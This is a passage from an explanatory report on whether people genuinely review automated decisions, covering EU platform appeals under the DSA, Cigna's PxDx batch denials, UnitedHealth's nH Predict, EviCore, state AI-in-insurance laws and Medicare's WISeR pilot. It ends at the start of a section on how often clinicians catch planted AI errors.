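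The gap is worst for suspended accounts, where users have the most to lose. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. According to the Centre, platforms sometimes say they can't find the post, send only the text of the user's profile, or argue that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21. The Centre calls that argument incorrect. YouTube similarly argues that the DSA doesn't cover comments.

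A default decision in the user's favour often changes nothing. It isn't binding, and a platform that wouldn't send the post has little reason to restore the account because of a ruling that doesn't discuss the post. The Centre hears from frustrated users every week, and it lacks consistent data on whether platforms follow its decisions. RTÉ reported that up to August 2025, Meta had carried out about half of the decisions it responded to. The Centre knew of only a handful of implemented decisions among more than 1,000 later ones on cases from three campaign groups.

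Even the 59% isn't an error rate for internal review, because people who go to an outside body tend to have strong cases or strong feelings, and campaign groups filed many of the hate speech disputes. The Centre also has an interest in showing that its work is needed. Still, its reviewers disagreed with most of the nearly 3,000 disputed decisions they examined, which would be unlikely if the platforms' internal review were careful. The reviewers upheld most of the few account suspensions they could examine, so platforms that withhold the evidence may be losing cases they would have won.

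### Complaints about the complaint system

In October 2025, the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the Commission considered appeals on Facebook and Instagram less effective because users couldn't explain why they disagreed or attach evidence. The Commission also objected to Meta's tools for reporting illegal posts. Ireland's media regulator had passed on dozens of complaints from users.

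If the Commission is right, Meta has the same problem as the American credit bureaus that turned letters into codes. Even a qualified moderator with plenty of time can't weigh an explanation that the user had no way to send. Meta denies any breach and says it has changed its reporting and appeal tools since the DSA took effect. The findings aren't final. If the Commission confirms them, the fine could reach 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

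People who report posts have also had trouble. *Rights Without Reach*, published in December 2025 by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested how platforms including YouTube, Facebook and X handle reports and complaints. According to *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a written question to the Commission by Pascal Arimont, a member of the European Parliament (Arimont, 2026), platforms removed only 57% of the illegal posts reported, even after HateAid had used every available remedy. Some cases went undecided for more than 180 days. The share of internal complaints that succeeded fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025.

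That fall could mean that platforms had become less willing to reconsider. It could also mean that their first decisions had improved, leaving only weak complaints, but the 57% makes this less convincing. HateAid chose which posts to report and judged them illegal itself, so its results don't describe complaints in general.

Arimont also asked how the Commission checks that platforms aren't deciding complaints solely by automated means. The Commission's apparent answer came out on February 26, 2026. MLex's summary, *Very large platforms' user reporting actively monitored, EU commission says* (2026), reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, said the Commission was actively monitoring how platforms handle reports and complaints, and pointed to its proceedings against Meta and X. The summary mentions no method for checking whether a person had decided a complaint.

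In another answer to Parliament that January, Virkkunen (2026) had defended the DSA's "robust appeal mechanisms" by saying that they had already restored millions of pieces of content. But platforms could have restored all of it without a moderator opening a single complaint. To enforce Article 20(6), the Commission would need records of what moderators saw and did in individual cases. Its powers over the largest platforms give it a better chance than any user of getting those records. These platforms must also undergo an independent audit every year.

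## How do health insurers use doctors to sign off denials?

American health insurers have less room than social media platforms to argue about who must review a case, because Medicare Advantage rules and many state laws require a licensed clinician to make or review denials based on medical necessity. Insurers employ doctors, usually called medical directors, to do this. Reporters and patients' lawyers have obtained internal records of how some of these doctors work, which show much more about the reviewers than anything platforms publish.

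### Before, during and after treatment

A prior authorization review happens before treatment, as AcademyHealth's *A Decisionmakers Guide to Competing Health Evidence* (2026) explains. A continued stay review happens while the patient is in a facility and determines whether the insurer will pay for more days. Insurers also review claims after treatment, when the provider sends the bill. If the insurer refuses to pay then, the patient has already had the care, but someone still has to cover the cost.

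A nurse typically screens a claim and a medical director reviews it before an insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds. Former insurance executives told ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, that processing such a denial can cost a few hundred dollars. An approval needs no doctor and costs almost nothing to process. The duty to involve a doctor therefore makes small claims expensive to refuse, and for years Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, paid many of them without reviewing them.

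An insurer doesn't need a doctor to reject a claim with a missing or invalid code. The public programmes Medicare and Medicaid also block wrongly coded claims automatically, though not on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system is harder to classify because the insurer uses it to answer a medical question by comparing codes.

### How PxDx works

A Cigna team led by Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, developed PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") more than a decade ago. The team listed tests and procedures with the illnesses for which Cigna would cover each one. Software compares the codes on a claim with this list and can approve payment if the diagnosis supports the procedure. Otherwise, it marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, who can sign a batch electronically. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that "we literally click and submit" and that it takes "all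 of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published figures from Cigna's internal records. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through the PxDx system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Three medical directors signed most of these denials. One denied 121,000 claims, and the other two denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000.

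Reviewing the claims at 30 seconds each would have taken 2,500 hours, which is about nine doctors' full-time work for the two months. Cigna would have needed nearly 180 doctors to spend ten minutes on each claim, enough time to open the patient's records.

Cigna's own estimates for one test suggest that, without bulk sign-off, it would have paid most of these claims. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. At the time, it paid for every one of these tests without review. Officials expected the change to add 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a conventional review cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna stood to save. Bulk sign-off made the denials profitable, and Cigna added the test to the list.

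### Cigna's defence

Cigna says PxDx was meant to pay correctly coded claims faster. It also points out that PxDx handled claims after treatment, so it didn't stop anyone from getting care. Its fullest defence is in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which Cigna and the patients suing it each summarised their case. Cigna says there that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It says they could work quickly because experts had already written the policies from the medical literature. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give its own figure in the filing.

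Cigna adds that its letters explained the reason for each denial and how to appeal, and that its doctors would reverse a denial if someone sent evidence that the test was necessary. Under most of its contracts, providers in its network shouldn't bill the patient for a denied claim. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The claim about faster payment is hard to assess because nobody outside Cigna knows how many claims PxDx approved. It doesn't hold for the nerve test, which Cigna had already been paying for without review. Muney told ProPublica that PxDx denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that", but also defended the system as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny. In Muney's view, having doctors review each of those claims would make medicine more expensive without making it more efficient.

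The argument about coverage policies is stronger. If a policy covers a test only for certain illnesses and the patient has none of them, a doctor who reads the whole file may reach the same answer as the software. In that case, experts made the medical judgment when they wrote the policy. But this holds only if the codes describe the patient properly. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims marked for denial lacked even basic information such as race and gender. A doctor who sees only the codes can't tell when they leave out the reason for the test.

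Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna used PxDx to refuse payment for the test. He appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid for it seven months after it was done.

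Few patients would go through an appeal for $350. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have stood without a second look. Ali Rogin reported for PBS News Hour, citing federal data, that customers of US insurers appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021. That figure covers denials of every kind, so it isn't directly comparable with Cigna's estimate.

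### The ruling in Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that it had promised decisions by a medical director but had used software instead. They also relied on a California law that allows only a competent licensed clinician to refuse care on grounds of medical necessity.

Cigna replied that its doctors made the decisions because they were the ones using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in his March 31, 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. Cigna's reading would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd held that this contradicted the plain language of the patients' health plans, even with the most deference the law allows. He also wrote, in addressing the California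 law, that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

The ruling clearly rejects nominal review, but it came before trial, when a judge has to assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Drozd didn't find that Cigna's doctors had spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

He also dismissed much of the case. All six plaintiffs lost their claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. A patient can therefore have a good argument that nobody reviewed a claim and still have no right to the money. Three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, lost their remaining claims as well. Cigna gave evidence that PxDx hadn't handled their insurance claims, because PxDx denials always came with a particular letter and these three hadn't received one. The patients suspected that Cigna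 often hid its use of PxDx but had no evidence.

Two legal claims survived. Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas could argue that Cigna had breached its duty to follow the terms of their plans. Dababneh and Abbas could also sue under California's unfair competition law, but Rentsch had waited too long. They can seek an order that changes how Cigna handles insurance claims, which would affect far more people than repaying a few bills would.

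Abbas has since left the case, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers have questioned its witnesses jointly for this case and *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the parties proposed October 29 for the patients' request to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. Cigna would reply in January 2027. It will oppose the request partly by arguing that each test has its own coverage policy, so each denial raises different questions. The patients answer that all the denials share the same lack of individual review.

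### UnitedHealth's predicted length of stay

UnitedHealth's nH Predict is used during treatment, mostly by nurses and therapists. The tool came from naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth bought in 2020 that manages patients' care after they leave hospital. UnitedHealth renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's. The software uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long someone will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility and what help they will need afterwards.

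UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how staff use the estimate. About 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, follow patients and can approve coverage but can't deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who reviews the patient's clinical information and applies Medicare's criteria. New medical directors receive eight to twelve weeks of training. UnitedHealth says that its medical directors don't rely on nH Predict, and that coordinators haven't used it for prior authorization since May 2023. Coordinators still use it to help schedule continued stay reviews, though UnitedHealth says their clinical judgment determines the dates.

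If the tool predicts that the woman with the repaired hip will stay 12 days, the coordinator might schedule a review for day 11. If her progress is unclear, a medical director who has never seen the prediction decides whether she can stay. A patient with a predicted stay of 20 days might not face that decision for another week. So the tool could affect who gets a denial and when, even if UnitedHealth is right that its doctors ignore it.

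Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that the nH Predict tool replaced doctors' decisions, while UnitedHealth calls it "a guide". The health news site STAT had reported on internal documents in which managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

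On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the goal to each patient, coordinators had almost no room to disagree with the software. If they applied it to a coordinator's average, one patient could stay longer, but others would have to leave early to compensate. Either version would pressure coordinators to refer patients for possible denial when their predicted days ran out, although coordinators could not issue denials themselves.

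In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on post-hospital care in Medicare Advantage. The insurer UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for such care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

These figures fit the patients' account but can't establish that nH Predict caused the increase. When UnitedHealth handed this work to naviHealth in July 2019, the staff and procedures changed as well as the software. Insurers also relaxed some approval requirements early in the pandemic, which may have kept the 2020 rate low. And the figures are for prior authorization, whereas the main dispute over nH Predict is about when stays end. A more informative study would compare patients with similar needs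 but different predicted stays, and check whether doctors denied more of those with shorter predictions.

The lawsuit may produce some of that evidence. Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the patients argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, which said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

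In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a magistrate judge mostly sided with the patients over UnitedHealth's attempt to limit the evidence it had to hand over. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how nH Predict works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, and how much the company expected to save by buying naviHealth. It must also produce records on how care coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined. It doesn't have to disclose the source code or the data, which will make the predictions harder to test, but the staff records matter more for determining whether employees felt free to depart from those predictions.

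No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the magistrate judge, Elkins (2026), gave the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent a wider group and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may change because, at a hearing on September 1, Elkins (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the lawsuit, gave the patients more time for their expert evidence, and told both sides to propose new deadlines.

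### EviCore's adjustable threshold

EviCore, which Cigna owns, reviews prior authorization requests for other insurers. Its clients' plans cover about 100 million people, according to beSpacific's *Not Medically Necessary*, which reprints the opening of an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. EviCore's software, which some insiders call "the dial", can automatically approve a request from the information a doctor's office enters, but can't refuse one. Requests it doesn't approve go to nurses and doctors, who consult EviCore's guidelines, and only a doctor can issue a final denial.

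The design is sensible in principle, since the patient gets either a quick approval or a human review. But EviCore can adjust the software to send more requests to reviewers, five former employees told ProPublica, and more reviews tend to lead to more denials.

Suppose, using invented figures, that EviCore receives 10,000 requests and its software approves 8,000. Doctors review the other 2,000 and deny 500 (25%). EviCore then raises the score needed for automatic approval, which sends another 2,000 requests to the doctors. These are easier cases, so the doctors deny only 10% of them, but total denials still rise from 500 to 700. The doctors haven't changed their standards, and they may have read every file carefully.

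The extra 200 refusals aren't necessarily wrong. A stricter threshold could catch unnecessary scans that the software used to approve, and an insurer that finds many of them has good reason to adjust the threshold. It could also refuse patients whose doctors' offices give up when asked for more paperwork. Someone would have to check a sample of the new refusals against the full medical records to tell these cases apart.

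### What the new state laws require

In 2024, California passed Senate Bill 1120, which deals directly with software. The state already had the clinician rule at issue in *Kisting-Leung*. Arizona (House Bill 2175), Maryland (House Bill 820), Nebraska (Legislative Bill 77) and Texas (Senate Bill 815) followed with their own acts in 2025, as did Washington in 2026.

| State and start date | What the clinician must do | Limit on software | Oversight |
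|---|---|---|---|
| California, January 2025 | Decide medical necessity after considering the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | May not deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds, or rely solely on group data | Regulators can inspect the software and fine insurers; a wilful violation by a health plan can be a crime |
| Texas, September 2025 | Direct the review process, under existing law | May not make a denial "wholly or partly"; administrative support is allowed | The insurance commissioner can audit its use at any time |
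| Maryland, October 2025 | Make the denial, under existing law | May not deny, delay or modify care, or rely solely on group data | Insurers report whether they used AI in denials; the commissioner can inspect it |
| Nebraska, January 2026 | Take part in the decision, since AI can't be its only basis | May not be the sole basis for a denial | Insurers must disclose their use of AI to the regulator, providers and patients |
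| Arizona, July 2026 | Review each denial individually, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | No separate limit | The state insurance department |
| Washington, 2026 act | Make any denial on medical grounds | May not be the sole means of denying care | The insurance commissioner |

Arizona's law addresses batch sign-off most clearly because it requires individual review, and a medical director who closes 50 claims with one click hasn't reviewed each one. The law covers both prior authorization and claims after treatment, though it doesn't mention AI. Nebraska's wording is easier to satisfy, because an insurer could argue that a denial rests on a doctor's signature as well as the software's output. Texas has the broadest ban, but a company could still say that its software only sorts claims and a doctor makes the whole decision.

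California's list of what the clinician must consider would make a system like PxDx hard to defend if the doctor saw only codes. The state's ban on relying solely on group data seems aimed at predictions like those of nH Predict. Most of these laws don't restrict the dial's threshold, because the dial itself never denies a request. A patient in California or Maryland might argue that software which sends an easy request to a reviewer "delays" care, but a regulator could hardly accept that argument in every case without discouraging human review altogether.

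Enforcement mostly depends on state officials asking for records. Officials will learn which insurers use AI from Maryland's reports and Nebraska's disclosures, but an insurer can truthfully report that it uses AI and that a doctor signs every denial. None of the six laws sets a minimum for how long a doctor must spend on each case.

### Plans beyond the reach of state law

Federal law puts many patients outside these protections. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which governs private employers' health plans, overrides most state laws that relate to those plans, except laws that regulate insurance. Drozd applied this exception to California's older clinician rule, reasoning that Californians can no longer accept a lower premium in exchange for decisions by someone or something other than a clinician.

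The exception helps only if the employer buys insurance. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire a company such as Cigna to run the plan. ERISA doesn't let states treat these self-funded plans as insurers, and they cover most Americans who get coverage through an employer. Workers in these plans can't rely on SB 1120, even if Cigna runs the plan.

Medicare Advantage patients can't rely on it either, because federal law overrides state rules for their plans, except those on licensing and solvency. A federal rule does require a clinician to review any denial their plan expects to issue, but the *Lokken* patients are suing over the wording of UnitedHealth's contract instead. In traditional Medicare, the government's contracts with AI vendors under a programme called WISeR require clinician review.

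People in self-funded plans can still argue that the company running the plan broke the plan's terms, as the patients in *Kisting-Leung* do. Their claims, like those of the *Lokken* patients, depend heavily on a sentence in the plan documents promising that a doctor will decide. Insurers usually draft those documents and could weaken that promise next year.

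## What happened when Medicare wrote clinician review into AI vendors' contracts?

Private insurers make their own promises about who will decide a claim, but in traditional Medicare the government pays the bills and sets the terms. On January 1, 2026, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In six states, technology companies now decide whether certain treatments qualify for coverage. Their software may approve a request, but a licensed clinician must review every denial. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a denial stands.

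### How a request moves through WISeR

Doctors in traditional Medicare had rarely needed approval before treating a patient. According to Tahir's *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026), WISeR introduced prior authorization for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. About 207,500 people in the six states had at least one of the listed treatments in 2024, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF expected the pilot to have a modest effect in its first year. Skin substitutes made up 83% of the spending, and CMS was separately cutting their price nationwide.

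CMS wants to stop treatments that do patients little good or put them at risk. Its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It also cites an evaluation of an earlier approval requirement for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, which found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. That is decent evidence that prior authorization can save money safely. But Medicare's ordinary contractors reviewed the ambulance requests, and they didn't earn more by refusing them.

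Under WISeR, a doctor sends a prior authorization request to the state's vendor, either directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims. The vendor normally has 72 hours to answer. Doctors may skip the request, but the vendor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, and that denials "cannot be performed solely by technology". The clinician who reviews a denial must have relevant expertise.

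After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. A formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has given the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay, so someone has to risk being left with the cost.

### What a denial is worth to the vendor

CMS works out the payment for a denied request in four steps, which it sets out in its call for applications and in CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*:

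1. It takes the average amount Medicare has paid for the treatment in that region, including related services on the same bill.
2. It applies a discount for savings Medicare would have made anyway. If the regional contractor used to refuse 3% of these claims as medically unnecessary, the discount is 3%.
3. It gives the vendor a percentage of what is left.
4. It reduces the payment if the vendor scored badly on accuracy or timeliness.

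The vendor's percentage may be as high as 20, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), which cites the trade magazine Modern Healthcare. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed the complaint when it sued CMS for records about the pilot.

Suppose a treatment costs Medicare $2,000 on average (an invented figure). After a 3% discount, the saving is $1,940. A vendor with a 20% share earns $388 for denying the request and nothing for approving it.

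CMS has built in some protection against wrongful denials. The vendor is paid only once, however many times it denies the same request within 120 days, and it bears the cost of reviewing each resubmission. If the doctor resubmits, CMS can hold the payment for up to a year to see whether the denial stands. The vendor gets nothing if it later approves the request, and CMS takes the money back if an appeal succeeds.

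These rules work when a doctor persists. If the doctor gives up after the first denial, or the patient won't risk a $2,000 bill to appeal, the vendor keeps its $388 even if the denial was wrong.

CMS's audits are supposed to catch wrongful denials that nobody contests, and the results affect the quality score. But a low score reduces payments by only 5 to 10%, according to a CMS reporting guide that EFF obtained. Suppose the vendor rightly denies 1,000 requests and earns $388,000. If it also wrongly denies another 300 and nobody contests them, it earns about $454,000 even after a 10% cut. The income from wrongful denials outweighs the cut once the vendor has made about 112 of them. The quality score is therefore a weak deterrent on its own. CMS's power to withhold all payment or remove a vendor from the pilot is a much stronger one, if CMS is willing to use it.

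By contrast, Medicare reimburses the regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they have no similar reason to prefer a denial. Medicare pays some auditors a share of the overpayments they recover, but those auditors examine only claims that Medicare has already paid.

### Late answers and blank letters

EFF's lawsuit produced about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026 and over 800 more in October. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes the October records. The September records include status reports from the pilot's first months. Vendors missed the 72-hour target for a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved.

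EFF presents these numbers as signs of excessive denial, and Virtix's record does look bad. But a denial could mean that the treatment wasn't necessary, that the doctor left out a document, or that the vendor made a mistake. The totals don't separate these causes, and some doctors may have won approval on a second try.

About a month before the pilot launched, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software lacked some functions and that it hadn't fully tested the system. CMS wouldn't postpone the start, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready, calling this "the only path available". Approval was the easy fallback because the pilot's rules require clinician review only for denials.

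Many patients in Ohio, Innovaccer's state, apparently didn't get the quick approvals that should have followed. In a March survey, doctors' offices complained of waiting weeks for an answer while patients were in pain. One had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that comes with a decision. The duty to have a clinician review denials didn't help these patients, because their requests hadn't yet been answered.

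CMS noticed many of these problems itself. It wrote to four of the six vendors between January and March, Hanson reported in the November 2026 Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

| Vendor and state | What CMS objected to | The vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and had resolved most of the causes |
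| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | It had joined the pilot late; the faults were technical and didn't affect clinical review |
| Virtix, Washington | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its denials raised questions about whether it was following the pilot's guidance | No written reply released |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal still wasn't working after an extension to February 5 | No written reply released |

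CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments if it missed further deadlines. As Hanson points out, this is what oversight should look like, and the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. Three of the four letters were mainly about deadlines, paperwork and a website, which CMS could easily see from outside. Only the letter to Virtix questioned the decisions themselves. Zyter's claim that its clinical review was unaffected may well be true, since clinicians can review cases carefully even if their company forgets to send its letters, but nothing in the exchange tests that claim.

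Hospitals in Washington also reported long waits in an April survey of 16 hospitals by the state's hospital association. Approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be finished in about two weeks. Tahir describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who travels two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection. On one trip in February, he learned that he now needed approval, so he had to go home and come back about a month later.

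### Approval rates in Oklahoma and Texas

Jeremy Friese, chief executive of Humata Health, the vendor in Oklahoma, told Think Global Health that the company approves 88% of requests immediately. He said a physician and a nurse review the other 12%, and many of those are also approved. He did not say how many, and said CMS was better placed to provide data on denials across the programme.

In Texas, where Cohere Health is the vendor, the reported approval rate rose from 62% to 84% after human review. Think Global Health took these figures from EFF's complaint, which attributes them to unnamed "officials" and cites two Washington Post articles from March 2026. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* traces them to Washington Post Intelligence, which RISE's *New report* describes as a service the newspaper had recently launched.

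EFF's complaint goes too far in using the figures to suggest that the pilot's "AI systems appear to be denying care at disproportionately high rates". At first, 62% of requests were approved, and the other 38% went on to a person. The software may only have lacked the information it needed to approve them. *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, from Georgetown University's Medicare Policy Initiative, describes the second figure as the overall approval rate after a physician's review. It also cautions that the data cover one state for a short time.

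On that reading, the two vendors compare as follows.

| Out of every 1,000 requests | Humata, Oklahoma | Cohere, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at first | 880 | 620 |
| Sent to human reviewers | 120 | 380 |
| Approved after human review | "many", but no number given | 220 |
| Still denied | 120 at most | 160 |

Even if Humata's reviewers refused every request they saw, its approval rate would be higher than Cohere's. Oklahoma's doctors may request different treatments or send better paperwork, or Humata may have set its software to approve more readily, so the higher rate doesn't show that Humata reviews more carefully. Cohere told Texas doctors that it approved most online requests in real time, according to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*, which is consistent with the 62%.

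The Texas figures are the better evidence that human review changes outcomes. About 58% of the requests that went to review ended in approval (220 of 380). If Cohere's physicians had denied every request the software didn't approve, the denial rate would have stayed at 62%.

But 58% isn't an override rate. If the software made no recommendation on these requests, the physicians had nothing to override. Some requests may also have been approved because doctors sent missing documents before the second decision. Cohere's chief medical officer expected approval rates to rise as doctors learned what to submit, which suggests that paperwork explained part of the gap. The figures also don't show how carefully anyone examined the 160 requests that stayed denied, the ones the clinician rule is meant to protect.

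Think Global Health also quotes an anonymous software engineer at one of the vendors, who claims that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the AI is little better than text-analysis software insurers have used for decades. The first claim rests on one person's word and conflicts with CMS's description of the pilot, but if true, it would mean the vendors' clinicians matter less than assumed.

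Neither EFF's account of the records nor the reporting on CMS's letters gives the time clinicians spent on a case or how often they disagreed with the software. According to EFF, the documents released so far include vendors' contracts and applications, the reporting guide, doctors' complaints, and status reports on technical faults, request numbers and decision speed. CMS's call for applications also mentions collecting the "time taken to reach a decision", but that runs from the request to the answer, so it can include two days in a queue as well as the 30 seconds someone spends reading the file.

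CMS's audits could be more informative, because the auditors check whether decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules. Suppose they compared 200 of Virtix's denials with the full medical records and found 10 mistakes. Virtix could reasonably argue that doctors had been sending it poor requests. If the auditors found 100 mistakes, it would hardly matter that a clinician had signed every denial.

### Fewer injections

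The pilot has reduced use of the treatments it targets. Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six pilot states with records from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer spinal steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

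The researchers also looked at services that CMS had planned to include but never did. Levin-Scherz notes in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) that use of these services didn't change significantly. The approval requirement therefore probably caused the drop in use of the services it covered. The effect was smaller in the second three months.

Denials alone could account for much of a drop this size if other states refused about as many requests as Texas. Delayed treatments and doctors who stopped making requests would add to it. Michael Barnett, one of the researchers, thinks doctors may be adapting quickly to the new system. If a doctor decides that an injection isn't worth the paperwork and doesn't submit a request, no clinician reviews the case and the vendor isn't paid for it.

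Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it couldn't answer the key question of "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". If most of it was wasteful, CMS's case for WISeR would be much stronger, even if its vendors' clinicians turned out to be hasty.

### Who makes the decision

In December 2025, four Democratic senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, whether CMS should have submitted the WISeR pilot to Congress before starting it. The answer depended on whether the pilot was a "rule" that substantially affected people outside the government. The Department of Health and Human Services, CMS's parent department, argued that the pilot was only guidance, that it was voluntary, and that it left Medicare's coverage criteria unchanged.

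The GAO disagreed in May 2026, concluding in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims from Medicare's regional contractors to the vendors. The contractors still issue the formal approval or denial, but they must follow the vendor's decision. The GAO added that the pilot was voluntary for the vendors but largely involuntary for doctors, who must either ask for approval or have the vendor examine their claims.

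The contractor's role resembles nominal review, because its name is on the denial but it has no authority to reach a different result. CMS could fairly reply that it never meant the contractor to be the safeguard, since the vendor's clinician has already reviewed the case. But that clinician works for a company that is paid only when a request is denied.

The GAO relied partly on a 1982 court ruling that changing who decides Medicare claims can affect people's rights even if the criteria stay the same. The GAO also thought the vendors' technology and pay could change which claims succeed. It acknowledged that CMS requires licensed clinicians to make the final decision on denials, and said the effects of the WISeR pilot were unclear. Its decision was about Congress's right to review WISeR, and it didn't find that any clinician had failed to read a file.

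### Congress and the December deadline

The GAO's decision let Democrats force a vote on repealing the pilot. On July 16, 2026, the Senate rejected the repeal 46 to 50, along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

Some Republicans had been more receptive in June, when the House Appropriations Committee, which they control, voted to stop the pilot, according to Olsen's *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (2026). The committee's spending bill would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. The committee had approved a similar ban in September 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law. The 2026 bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that let the pilot continue.

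That law expires on December 11, 2026, and opponents could try to add a ban to its replacement. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, and a House Democratic task force has recommended ending WISeR, but a repeal resolution would also need the president's signature. If Congress doesn't act and CMS keeps to its schedule, the pilot will run until the end of 2031. CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and treatments.

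## How often do human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

The published WISeR records don't show which of the software's recommendations were wrong, so nobody can tell from them how many of its mistakes the clinicians caught. Researchers avoid this problem by planting mistakes and counting how many people notice them. The results vary widely with the task, but in two of the clearest experiments even the best group missed more than half.

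### Planted mistakes

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one of these experiments, in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
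|---|---|---|
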